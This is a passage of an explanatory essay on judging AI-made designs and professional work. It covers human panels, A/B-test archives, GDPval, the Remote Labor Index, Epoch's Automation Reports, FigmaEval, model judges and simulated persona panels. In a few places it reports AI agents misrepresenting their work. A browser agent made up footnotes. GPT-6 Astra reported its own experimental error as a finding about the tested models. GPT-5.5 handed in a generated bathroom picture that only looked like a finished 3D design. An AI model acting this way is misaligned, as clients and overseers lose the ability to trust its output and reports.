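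That looks far better than the fifteen practitioners' result, but the two groups judged different tests. Some of the WiserUI-Bench pairs come from GoodUI, which publishes its results online, so the answers may have been in a model's training data. Bougie and colleagues report that their own system was right 62.1% of the time in one order, 86.4% in the other and 44.3% in both orders. The first two figures imply at least 48.5% in both orders, so at least one of the three is wrong.

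Models are also poor at estimating how much a change matters. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* used a model in place of the readers in an archive of tests from the media site Upworthy. The model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on people, but adjusting them with data from real readers removed the shortfall.

Some of the published winners are wrong too. GoodUI acknowledges that many published results come from tests with too few users, and that people prefer to publish their successes. Researchers reported that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%, but three later tests, each with over 2,000 times as many users, found effects about a hundred times smaller. If the listed winner is wrong in one test out of five, a judge who picks the better version 65% of the time will appear to be right only 59% of the time (0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2). Some of the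 poor scores may therefore be due to errors in the tests.

A design can win a short test and still drive customers away later, for example by hiding the delivery charge until the last screen. A retailer can use past tests to learn whether its judges predict sales, but it shouldn't train them to prefer every winning design.

### Attractive designs that seem easier to use

Good looks are one likely source of shared error. In 1995 Masaaki Kurosu and Kaori Kashimura showed 252 people in Japan 26 layouts for the screen of a cash machine, and asked how beautiful each one was and how easy it looked to use. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.59. Features meant to make the machine easier to use, such as putting the keys in the order people need them, were much less strongly related to how easy it looked. Noam Tractinsky repeated the experiment in Israel in 1997, expecting cultural differences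 to weaken the correlation, but it was stronger.

For *What Is Beautiful Is Usable* (2000), Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar had 132 people carry out tasks on simulated cash machines. The layouts ranged from attractive to ugly, and some of the machines were slow and had buttons that didn't always respond. Even after using the machines, people rated the attractive ones as more usable, while the delays and faulty buttons had little effect on their ratings.

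Later experiments haven't always found this. In 2004 Marc Hassenzahl had people rate different "skins" for a music player, and found that beauty had little to do with how practical they thought each one was. *Is Beautiful Really Usable?* (Tuch, Roth and colleagues, 2012) had 80 people shop in one of four versions of an online store, which was either attractive or ugly and either easy or hard to use. The store's looks didn't affect how usable people found it, but people who struggled to use it became frustrated and then found it less attractive.

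Attractive design may also make a product actually easier to use, so a judge who expects the better-looking checkout to work better could be right. Sonderegger and Sauer (2010) gave 60 teenagers one of two simulated mobile phones with the same functions. Those with the attractive phone rated it as more usable and finished their tasks faster.

These results are easier to reconcile if looks influence people less when they have other evidence to judge by. A short delay at a cash machine may not annoy anyone enough to change their mind, but failing to find a product in a shop does. The experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this. Still, the effect is most consistent when people judge from pictures alone, as many design panels do. For example, Luera and colleagues' crowd workers rated whether each interface "looks easy to use" without using it.

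### What a screenshot hides

A screenshot of an online checkout shows the layout, wording and any prices. It doesn't show what happens when the bank declines a card, whether the back button empties the basket, or how long the shopper waits for confirmation. Bougie and colleagues say that screenshots don't let their system fully capture problems with navigation, slow feedback, error recovery and form filling, because these often appear only over several steps.

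Their results are consistent with this. When the question was visual quality, their system chose the better of two screen designs 79% of the time. They then tested it on WebDevJudge, a collection of human preferences between websites that AI models had built from the same request. Every model that saw only images agreed poorly with people, and theirs was only modestly better than the rest. They suggest that some preferences depended on how the sites behaved and whether the sites did what was requested.

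This is plausible, but the sites differed more in content and layout than the other pairs did, which could also have made them harder to judge. To isolate the effect of the screenshots, researchers would have to show them to some judges, let others use the same sites, and compare both groups' votes with how well real users manage.

Judges may miss the site's faults even when they can use it. The people who compared working websites for Gao and colleagues spent less than a minute on each pair, too little time to complete most checkouts. The retailer should give every judge the same task. For example, each judge could put two pairs of shoes in the basket, go back to change a size, type a card number with a digit missing, correct it and finish the order. The panel will get through fewer designs because each comparison will take longer, but the judges will encounter the parts of a checkout where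 shoppers are likely to give up.

A single session can't show how well a checkout serves customers over several weeks. An extra confirmation page may reassure a new customer but irritate one who orders every Friday, and nobody can tell on the first visit whether the shop will remember their address on the second. To find such problems, the retailer could ask a dozen regular customers to use a new checkout for a month and note each time it gets in their way.

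### When there is no outcome to check

A retailer can test a checkout on customers later, but a funder usually can't find out whether the research proposals it rejected would have worked, because nobody carries them out. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark deals with this by treating agreement among experienced AI safety researchers as the correct answer, but the researchers often disagreed.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of these researchers judged each set of three proposals, scoring every proposal from 1 to 5 and stating how confident they were. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

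Researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. But for strongly confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after. Baig and colleagues measured agreement against the two researchers who had not been in the same discussion, so the rise can't simply come from partners persuading each other. Averaging the partners' pre-discussion scores gave only 57% agreement.

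The benchmark includes a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. The two proposals could come from different research questions, which gave many more pairs. One proposal would have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs, so each was limited to ten, which left 92 pairs.

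Baig and colleagues' estimate that researchers are 77% accurate on these pairs comes from proposal scores, not from researchers taking the test. For each proposal, they randomly picked a score from one of the researchers outside the discussion, then checked which proposal in the pair had the higher score. This resembles a funder sending each proposal to a different reviewer. Their summary of the work also gives a more usual comparison, which uses only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. That comparison gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs. The estimate falls to 70% without the pairs that contain the four most common proposals.

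The 19 AI models scored between 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 came first, one point ahead of Kimi K3, but the order means little because the margin of error was about ten points either way. When Fable 5 could see the research questions, it was right on 69% of the pairs of proposals that answered different questions, but on only 31% of those that answered the same question. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although judges were told not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on the 18 same-question pairs.

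Filtering for agreement may have left only the easy cases. Four researchers could each compare three pairs of proposals for each of 45 questions, which made about 540 possible comparisons. Only 19 passed the tests for confidence and score gap. A funder choosing between answers to the same question would mostly face pairs that failed these tests, on which the researchers barely agreed.

Judging by the models' scores, pairs that are easy for researchers are not easy for models. Baig and colleagues checked whether models did better on pairs where the other researchers backed the official answer. Fable 5 was right on 64% of the 63 pairs where they did and 56% of the 16 where they didn't, while Kimi K3 did about equally well on both. Sixteen contested pairs are too few to show whether agreement makes a pair easier for a model. Starting with clear cases is still reasonable, because a judge who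 misses a large difference probably can't be trusted to detect a small one.

The benchmark also depends heavily on a few people's taste. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 correct answers, and three supplied 79. In the standard version of the test, the model is told to predict how a particular researcher scored the proposals. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of earlier verdicts, the models often based their predictions on which techniques that researcher seemed to like. A model could raise its score this way without getting better at recognising good research.

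Agreement doesn't show that the researchers are right, either. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements from the discussions by main cause. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. In 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. Settling those disagreements requires doing the research.

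Where researchers have carried out the proposed work, experts' predictions about it have held up poorly. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si et al. (2025) asked 25 experts which of two ideas in language processing had performed better in published experiments. The experts were right 48.9% of the time, while a model trained for the task was right 64.4% of the time. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out an idea from either an expert or an AI model. Reviewers had rated the AI's ideas higher on paper, but those ideas' scores fell much more than the experts' did once reviewers saw the finished projects. Neither study was about AI safety, and some safety proposals deal with future systems that nobody can yet test.

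Low agreement can also make a comparison look more informative than it is. Baig and colleagues asked researchers to compare AI-written proposals with reworded human ones, and each kind won about half the time. The researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, and coin tosses would have produced the same tie, so the result is weak evidence that the AI writes proposals as well as people do. A funder that wants better evidence about its panel could pick a few rejected proposals at random each year, fund them too, and have reviewers who don't know which were rejected judge the results.

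## Judging AI work against a professional standard

Even a panel whose preferences match real quality may only tell the retailer which of ten bad checkouts is least bad. To find out whether any is fit to ship, the organisers need a fixed standard, which they usually get by comparing the AI's work with a paid professional's.

### Better than its rivals, or good enough to use

Suppose a retailer has two AI tools each design a checkout for the same ten briefs, and a checkout must score at least 6 out of 10 for quality to be worth shipping. Tool A's checkouts all score 5. Tool B's score 4 on eight briefs and 8 on the other two. Tool A wins eight of the ten comparisons and ranks first, but the retailer could use two of tool B's checkouts and none of tool A's. So a ranking can put the tools in the wrong order for a retailer that only cares about usable work.

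The Bradley–Terry model can't show whether a tool's work is good enough, because the strengths it assigns have no natural zero. Entering a professional's checkouts as another competitor adds a reference point, but that point may be too high or too low. A tool can lose every comparison and still produce checkouts the shop could use if the professional's work is far better than the shop needs, and it can win with a checkout that nobody should ship if the professional did a poor job.

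Software has the same problem even though programs can test it. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real fixes to open-source projects, counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), current maintainers of the projects reviewed passing fixes by five AI models across 95 tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix, and they would have rejected many of the AI fixes.

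Maintainers can be inconsistent or too strict, so METR also had them review the benchmark's human-written reference fixes and adjusted the AI's results accordingly. A retailer could do the same with checkouts that other shops use successfully. If its designers would ship 80% of those and 40% of the AI's, the AI's adjusted rate is 40/80, or 50%. The adjustment assumes that the designers are equally likely to reject good work from either source, and it doesn't correct for bad checkouts that they approve.

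An acceptance rate also applies only to similar jobs. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, while those in an earlier METR study of 18 tasks changed over 500. METR warns against comparing the two results directly.

### GDPval: one professional's work as the yardstick

OpenAI's GDPval measures AI work on each task against the work of someone who does that job. Patwardhan and colleagues chose nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP, then picked the occupations in each that earn the most in total and are mainly digital. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied the finished product, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design file. The full set has 1,320 tasks. Experts graded 220 of them, which come with up to 17 reference files each.

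The graders read the request and the reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explained their ranking in detail. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, each comparison gives the model a win, a tie or a loss against the human.

Two GDPval experts agreed 71% of the time. If ties were rare and the human and the model won about equally often, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.42, compared with 0.248 for the designers in DesignPref. One likely reason for the difference is that GDPval's experts could base more of their judgments on facts. When they preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions, which is easier to agree about than whether a layout is too busy.

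The experts may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the filenames but did not edit the style or content, because that would have changed the work being tested.

A design panel could check whether such clues affect its votes by asking judges, after each vote, which checkout they think a person made. If the judges are right much more than half the time, the organisers can compare the votes of those who recognised the AI's work with the votes of those who didn't. Some clues are also real faults, which an expert should mark down whoever did the work. For example, Gemini and Grok frequently failed to supply a promised file.

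In the 2025 results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Because this measure counts ties in the model's favor, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50% if there were any ties. If experts called 20% of comparisons a tie, for example, that model would win 40% and lose 40%, so it would score 60%. On the stricter measure, which counts only wins, it would score 40%. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports both measures, so a reader has to check which one a headline uses.

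Those scores are out of date. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts by February 2026, and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did even better.

Whether an AI model matches professional work depends on which professional did the task. Suppose the model's checkout pages win half their comparisons with an average designer's, and a top designer's pages beat the average designer's 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the AI's pages would win 30% of their comparisons with the top designer's.

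The result also depends on how the organisers set up the model. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling it to turn its files into images and check the layout, which eliminated the squares. The prompt also cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64% and raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, so a client who cares mostly about appearance might rank the two differently from one who cares mostly about accuracy.

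In Epoch AI's article, the researcher Anson Ho argues that GDPval has fallen short as an early sign of automation because models matched the experts while AI's effect on the economy stayed small. A few months is a short time for such a test, since electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out. Ho's stronger criticism is that benchmarks favour clean, self-contained tasks. GDPval gives the model all the context in a single request, whereas a retailer's designer may spend days finding out what the retailer wants.

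### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index measures more directly whether the work is good enough to pay for. Scale Labs and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built it from projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, the index has 240 projects in 23 fields, including graphic design, architecture, animation and web apps. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours per project.

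Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the paid professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main metric, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes passing work both as work a paying client would accept and as work at least as good as the professional's. These standards can differ, since a client may be content with a slightly worse logo. Evaluators who can see a better logo from the professional may also be stricter than a real client, who sees only the one they paid for.

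The best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. In results first published in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. Out of 240 projects, the best result rose from 6 accepted to 38. The 95% interval for Fable 5 is about 12% to 21%, counting only the uncertainty from which projects happened to be in the index. Opus 4.8 was only five projects ahead of GPT-5.5, which is weak evidence that it is better.

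The first figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. 新智元 reports that the rate would still have been 14.6% if the model had failed all of the remaining 22. The later figure implies that it passed three of them.

Some of the rise may come from better working conditions. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics chip when they needed one, and a desktop with over 30 professional programs. A second AI agent also criticised each piece as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was usually $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. Rerunning an older model under the same conditions would show how much of the rise came from the models.

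One of the projects shows why evaluators have to open the files. A client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted an accurate new plan, furniture options, and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, with no surface materials. If the client had asked to see the basin on the other wall, there would have been no usable model to render it from, and a builder couldn't have trusted the picture's proportions.

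Fable 5's ring design failed on a smaller detail, the prongs that hold the stone. The client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models' attempts, which is all a ranking would have recorded, but up close the prongs were crudely rounded. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's projects as examples, including the ring and the bathroom, and says none would pass as finished work.

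Mistakes by evaluators matter more here than in a ranking. Suppose a model's work is really acceptable on 2% of projects, and each evaluator gives the wrong verdict 3% of the time:

- One evaluator accepts 0.02 × 0.97 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.9% of projects.
- The majority of three independent evaluators accepts about 2.3%.

A single judge more than doubles the apparent success rate, because nearly all the work is bad and even rare mistakes let a lot of it through. Judging more projects doesn't remove this error. One judge per checkout may be enough to rank AI tools, but measuring a low acceptance rate takes several. The judges also have to make different mistakes, since they will all accept the fake bathroom if none of them opens the 3D model.

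Clients can't assume that short jobs are safe to hand over to AI. On the Remote Labor Index, the models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly on jobs that took humans longer. The Center for AI Safety gives music transcription as an example of work that a skilled person can do quickly but AI still can't do, while models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

### Epoch's Automation Reports: the standard for employees

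Epoch AI judges AI work by the standard it sets for its own staff. In Ho's February 2026 article, the forerunner of the Automation Reports, a task counted as done only if Ho would want to use the result. None of the three tasks met that standard. Claude Code built a working web page for one of Epoch's economic models, but many of the page's predictions were far from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after two rounds of feedback with about forty comments in all, it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browser agent, asked to move a finished article onto two websites, made up the footnotes.

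The October report was more systematic. Six models each did 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

Epoch graded the work by hand, and a score of 100% on its rubric means Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. The two leading models averaged 65%, but Hong and colleagues point out that they may have met the easier items, so the score doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to that standard. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A mistake like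 that can make the whole experiment useless, however many other rubric items the work meets.

A model can also have a high average score while rarely producing acceptable work. If a rubric has ten items and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰). Real items aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be higher, but still well below 82%.

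In Hong's November report, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the rubrics, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index. Two models with almost the same rank can therefore be very different to work with. The choice of standard also mattered, because two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

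The October summary doesn't report how many people graded each piece, or whether they knew an AI had made it. Staff judging whether AI can do their jobs have an obvious reason to be strict, though a rubric limits the effect on the score. Epoch could test for this bias by adding colleagues' anonymized work to the pieces being graded, much as METR did with the human fixes.

This would also show how often a person meets the standard on the first attempt. Epoch would have sent back all of the AI's work, but most workplaces revise good employees' first drafts too. If Epoch's staff would average 90% on a first draft, Fable 5.2's score of 82% is 8 points below theirs rather than 18.

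Epoch's choice of tasks also makes it more likely that the models will fail every task. If Epoch had kept the basic chart task, the October report would probably have recorded a success. If it keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the models may still fail every remaining task even as they take over more of the work.

### Why the three tests give such different answers

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI work with a paid professional's. GPT-5.2 matched the experts on GDPval but automated only 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

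The kind of work is a better explanation than its length. Much of the index consists of 3D models, video and audio, which require specialised software, while many GDPval tasks end in a document or a spreadsheet. The freelance projects also took people about four times as long on average, but length probably isn't the main reason, since success on the index doesn't fall as jobs get longer. The pass mark may also matter. To separate its effect from that of the kind of work, the organisers could ask the same experts both whether each piece of work is better than the professional's and whether they would accept it.

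| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's Automation Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the bar | The professional who did the task | A reasonable client, with a freelancer's work for comparison | Epoch, by its standard for employees |
| Work judged | 220 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects in 23 fields | 11 tasks from one organisation (October) |
| Who judges | Three experts in the occupation for each piece of work | Human evaluators at Scale Labs | Epoch, by hand |
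| What would move the result | A stronger or weaker professional; how ties count | Stricter evaluators; whether they open every file; the agent's tools and budget | A different rubric; human first drafts as a baseline; keeping tasks that AI can do |

OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety have also built automated graders, but both still treat human verdicts as the standard.

The retailer could combine the best parts of these tests. It could pay a designer to answer the same 30 briefs as the AI tools and mix the results without labels. At least three judges would place an order on each checkout and decide whether they would ship it before comparing it with any other, because seeing a better checkout first might lead them to reject one that was good enough. If each checkout takes a designer 7.5 hours at $90 an hour, all 30 would cost $20,250. That may be more than the judging costs, but the retailer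 can reuse the designer's checkouts to test every new tool.

### How often the work has to be acceptable

A tool doesn't need to pass every time to be worth using. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed an arrangement in which an expert asks a model for the work, reviews it, tries again if it isn't good enough, and eventually does the job without the model if no attempt succeeds. They found that this could save time and money. With a single attempt, the expected time is:

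T = r + (1 − p) × h

An expert who reviews the AI's work, and does the job alone if that work is unacceptable, saves time on average if p is greater than r/h. Here r is the review time, p is the probability that the AI's work is acceptable, and h is the time the expert needs to do the job alone. If reviewing a checkout takes an hour and designing one takes 7.5 hours, the tool saves time once more than about 13% of its checkouts are acceptable. At 40%, the expected time falls to 5.5 hours, a saving of about a quarter.

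The best of ten tools can still fall below 13%. The formula assumes that unacceptable work is worth nothing and that the reviewer can always tell whether work is acceptable. Fixing a nearly good checkout may be quicker than starting again, though Ho found the opposite with the article. A reviewer who approves a checkout with a broken payment form could lose the shop far more money than the saved hours were worth.

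## Model judges in place of human ones, or alongside them

Reviewing many checkouts at an hour each takes a lot of a designer's time, so the retailer may want another AI model to review them instead. An AI model that gives the verdict in place of a human judge is called a model judge.

Using model judges instead of people saves a lot of time and money. For the design benchmark FigmaEval, three AI models each assessed 924 sets of screens three times and gave a reason for every score. If a designer needed 15 minutes per assessment, the same work would take 2,079 hours and cost about $187,000 at $90 an hour. Supporters also argue that model judges agree with people nearly as often as people agree with each other, which is true of only some tasks. Even a judge that agrees fairly well with people can badly misjudge how much of the work is good enough to use.

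### FigmaEval

Huang, Gao and colleagues at the AI company SenseTime released *FigmaEval* in November 2026. It tests how well AI models design apps in Figma, a program professional designers use to lay out screens. Its 84 tasks require 783 screens in total. Professional designers turned public design files into briefs that specify the content but hide the original layout. The brief for a burger-ordering app, for example, requires a picture, a price, a portion control and a spice scale, but leaves their arrangement to the model. Eleven models each had up to 90 minutes per task.

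Professional designers then compared two unlabelled designs for the same brief, in random left-right order. They could inspect the screenshots and the editable files, and could call a tie.

The model judges were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They scored each design separately on 22 criteria worth 53 points, using screenshots and a summary of how the file was organised. On the criterion for button emphasis, for example, a design got three points if the important action stood out and none if a destructive action, such as deleting an order, looked like the default. For each score, the judge had to name the screen and describe what it saw there. The researchers averaged the nine totals for each design and counted the higher-scoring design as the models' choice.

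| What the model judges scored | Agreement with designers' votes | Kendall's tau between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 65.6% | 0.600 |
| Six broad qualities | 71.2% | 0.733 |
| All 22 criteria | 76.6% | 0.764 |

The detailed rubric clearly helped, but some of the gain may come from the finer scale. Coarser scores tie more often, and a tie counted as a disagreement unless the designer had also called a tie.

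The two rankings of the eleven models were also close. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in both, winning 78.0% of the designers' comparisons, and Gemini 3.5 Flash came last with 14.4%. The rankings put 48 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order and six in opposite orders, and the remaining pair was tied in the designers' ranking. All six reversals were among five models that each won between 46.8% and 49.5% of their comparisons, so the designers hardly distinguished them.

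The 76.6% agreement on individual designs is less impressive than it looks. If the designers compared every pair of models about equally often, the published ratings imply that always choosing the design from the higher-rated model, without looking at either design, would match about 69% of the votes. The judges that gave a single overall score did worse than this baseline. On the other hand, averages of nine scores rarely tie, so nearly every tie a designer called lowered the judges' agreement. Huang and colleagues don't report how many designers voted or how often two designers agreed, so it is unclear whether 76.6% is close to the rate at which designers agree with each other.

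Two of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were also contestants. They showed no obvious sign of favouring themselves, since they ranked first and fourth respectively both with the designers and on the rubric. Publishing each judge's scores separately would test this better.

Model judges can also inspect things that a busy designer might skip. On one task, designs by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash got similar scores for appearance, 19.0 and 19.4 out of 26. But Sonnet had grouped related elements so that an editor could move a section in one piece, and DeepSeek had not, so they scored 2.0 and 0.1 out of 2 for file structure. The written reasons were also useful for diagnosis. They cited excessive empty space in 70% of designs and contradictions in data or logic in 68%, such as a progress bar that didn't match its number.

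### Why the Remote Labor Index's judge overshot

Ranking designs is easier than deciding whether a client would accept them. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built a judge that opens the AI's work and the professional's, inspects both as a client would, and decides whether the AI's work is acceptable. The organisers tuned it on four earlier AI systems, adjusting a single threshold until its overall acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models:

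| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the systems well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But these rates mean that, of GPT-5.5's work on 240 projects, people accepted 15 and the judge accepted 43. Even if the judge accepted all 15 that people did, its other 28 acceptances, or 65%, were wrong.

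The Center for AI Safety says that judging this work requires the same skills as doing it. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, for example, a judge has to open the 3D project in professional software, which AI agents are still poor at using.

Tuning the threshold couldn't have fixed this, because matching the overall acceptance rate only makes wrong acceptances equal wrong rejections on the work used to set it. Suppose 33 of 1,000 older projects were acceptable, and the judge accepted 33 but only 15 of the right ones. Its rate would be correct despite 18 wrong acceptances and 18 wrong rejections. If newer models then produced many more projects that look finished but have hidden faults, wrong acceptances would rise without a matching rise in wrong rejections, and the judge's rate would be too high.

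The newer models used an AI critic to improve their work, which may have made this worse. Work that has already passed one AI critic may be more likely to pass an AI judge that misses the same flaws. The Center for AI Safety doesn't list this as a cause, but it could check by running the judge on work done without the critic.

### Results from GDPval and the designers' TASTE dataset

OpenAI trained a model to compare two pieces of work the way GDPval's experts do. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

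These figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often couldn't handle them. It had no internet access, so it couldn't check tasks such as finding music online, and it could only run Python programs. It also lacked some fonts, so a professional's document might look different to the grader than to a client.

Model judges did much worse on the designers' TASTE dataset of AI-made graphics. Zhu and colleagues tested six open vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, and three smaller models that other researchers had trained to score images. They didn't train any of them on designers' choices. The models agreed with the majority of five designers 49.9% to 54.3% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The best, HPSv2.1, was trained on over 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, but those preferences evidently transfer poorly to posters and logos.

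The order of the images explains much of the vision-language models' poor performance. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and gave half a point when a model changed its choice. Depending on the model, this happened on 44% to 87% of pairs. When a model chose the same image both times, it agreed with the designers 55% to 66% of the time. The smallest Qwen model changed its choice on 77.5% of pairs, and its overall score of 53% implies that it agreed with the designers on about 63% of the rest. A much larger Qwen model changed its choice less often but had almost the same overall score.

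Showing a model some expert ratings first may improve its judgments. In *AI Judges in Design*, Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues gave models nine descriptions of engineering sketches with an expert's ratings, much as human judges are given anchor examples. Adding more examples didn't improve the results. The best judges used OpenAI's older reasoning models, o1 and o3, and matched the experts at least as well as two-thirds of trained novices did. On creativity and drawing quality, they sometimes came closer to an expert's ratings than another expert did. These results are encouraging for early sketches, where judges rate a general impression, but they don't show that a model can find the faults in a finished checkout.

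### Why the percentages aren't comparable

It would be a mistake to conclude from these figures that models judge apps well, office work fairly well and posters badly.

| Test | What the model judge had to match | Model judges | People on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigmaEval | One designer's choice between two app designs | 76.6% | Not reported |
| GDPval | One expert's comparison of two pieces of work | 66% | 71% |
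| Designers' TASTE dataset | The majority choice of five designers | 50% to 54% | About 60%, for one designer against the other four |
| Remote Labor Index | The share of GPT-5.5's projects that people accept | 17.9% | 6.25% |

FigmaEval's contestants ranged from very good to very poor, so many of its pairs were easy to judge. The four image models in the TASTE dataset were closer in quality, and two designers ranked a pair of their images the same way only 55% to 61% of the time. No judge could have reached 77% agreement with individual designers on those pairs. The two studies also scored indecision differently. One gave half a point for an inconsistent choice, while the other usually gave no credit when a designer chose a tie.

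The judges also differed. FigmaEval averaged nine assessments by much newer models using a detailed rubric, while the TASTE dataset used open vision-language models with up to 33 billion parameters. Finding out how much of the difference comes from the judges would require running FigmaEval's judges on the TASTE images.

The most informative comparison for a model judge is with people who judged the same work. In that comparison, GDPval's grader scores five points below an expert, and the best untrained scorer of graphics scores about six points below a designer.

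### Simulated users and persona panels

Some researchers have models play particular users instead of expert judges. PerceptUI, a system by Bougie and colleagues, predicts how a given person would answer a question about a screenshot. It learns from real people's answers. For each answer, a larger model explains why it suited that person better than the alternatives, and PerceptUI learns to write such an explanation before answering. Another step revises PerceptUI's instructions based on its mistakes.

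The researchers checked PerceptUI's predictions against the winners of past A/B tests, designers' choices between screens, and website visitors' ratings. Each supports a different use. GPT-5 without special training predicted the designers' choices correctly 55% of the time and PerceptUI 79%, so learning from human answers made a large difference. A retailer could reasonably use PerceptUI to narrow down early mock-ups.

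PerceptUI predicted how people would rate websites for qualities such as trustworthiness and expected ease of use. It gave the exact answer 56.3% of the time when it had the person's profile, and 47.6% with a generic one. Always giving the most common answer would score 31.4%. When PerceptUI was trained without the explanations, its accuracy fell to 10.8%. A score so far below that of always giving the most common answer suggests that something else was wrong with that version, so it is poor evidence of how much the explanations help.

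Bougie and colleagues warn against using the system to replace people and note that it may reproduce stereotypes about age, disability or culture. They also say its explanations shouldn't be taken as the real reasons for someone's answer.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Judge*, simulate a whole panel. They created 1,000 personas with different personalities, ages, jobs and experience with technology, and asked each about its attitudes. For each design brief, the system picks five personas, including two that are alike and two that are very different. The five rate a screenshot from 1 to 5 on qualities such as trust and control, keeping their ratings consistent with their earlier answers. They then read each other's reasons and may revise their ratings. The final score gives somewhat more weight to personas that have relevant experience or resemble the product's intended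 users.

The researchers collected five human ratings for each of 7,000 AI-made screens. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the judging in all three methods they compared:

| Method | Correlation with the average human rating | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, no persona | 0.716 | 0.435 |
| Average of five differently worded requests | 0.789 | 0.277 |
| Persona panel | 0.922 | 0.110 |

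Averaging several answers accounts for only about a third of the improvement in correlation, so the personas or their discussion seem to add something.

The result also implies that the human raters agreed remarkably well. The panel's root-mean-square error was 0.138 points. Even a perfect predictor would miss the average of five people's overall scores by the noise in that average, so one person's overall score could have varied by only about 0.138 × √5, or 0.31 points, around the general view. That is possible, because each overall score is itself an average of five ratings, but it is a narrow spread for opinions about interfaces. Repeating the study with new raters would be a valuable check.

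Wu and colleagues also report that their simulated groups of users agree about which AI model is best overall but disagree about qualities such as control. A retailer might want to know this about its customers, but a high correlation with the average rating is no evidence that real groups disagree in the same places. To test that, the organisers would need ratings from enough real members of each group, such as pensioners, to compare with the simulated ones.

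### Testing whether a model can replace a judge

Before replacing any of its designers, the retailer can test a model judge on its own checkouts. In the method that Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose, the question is whether the model would be a better choice than another person, given how much less it costs. The test works like this:

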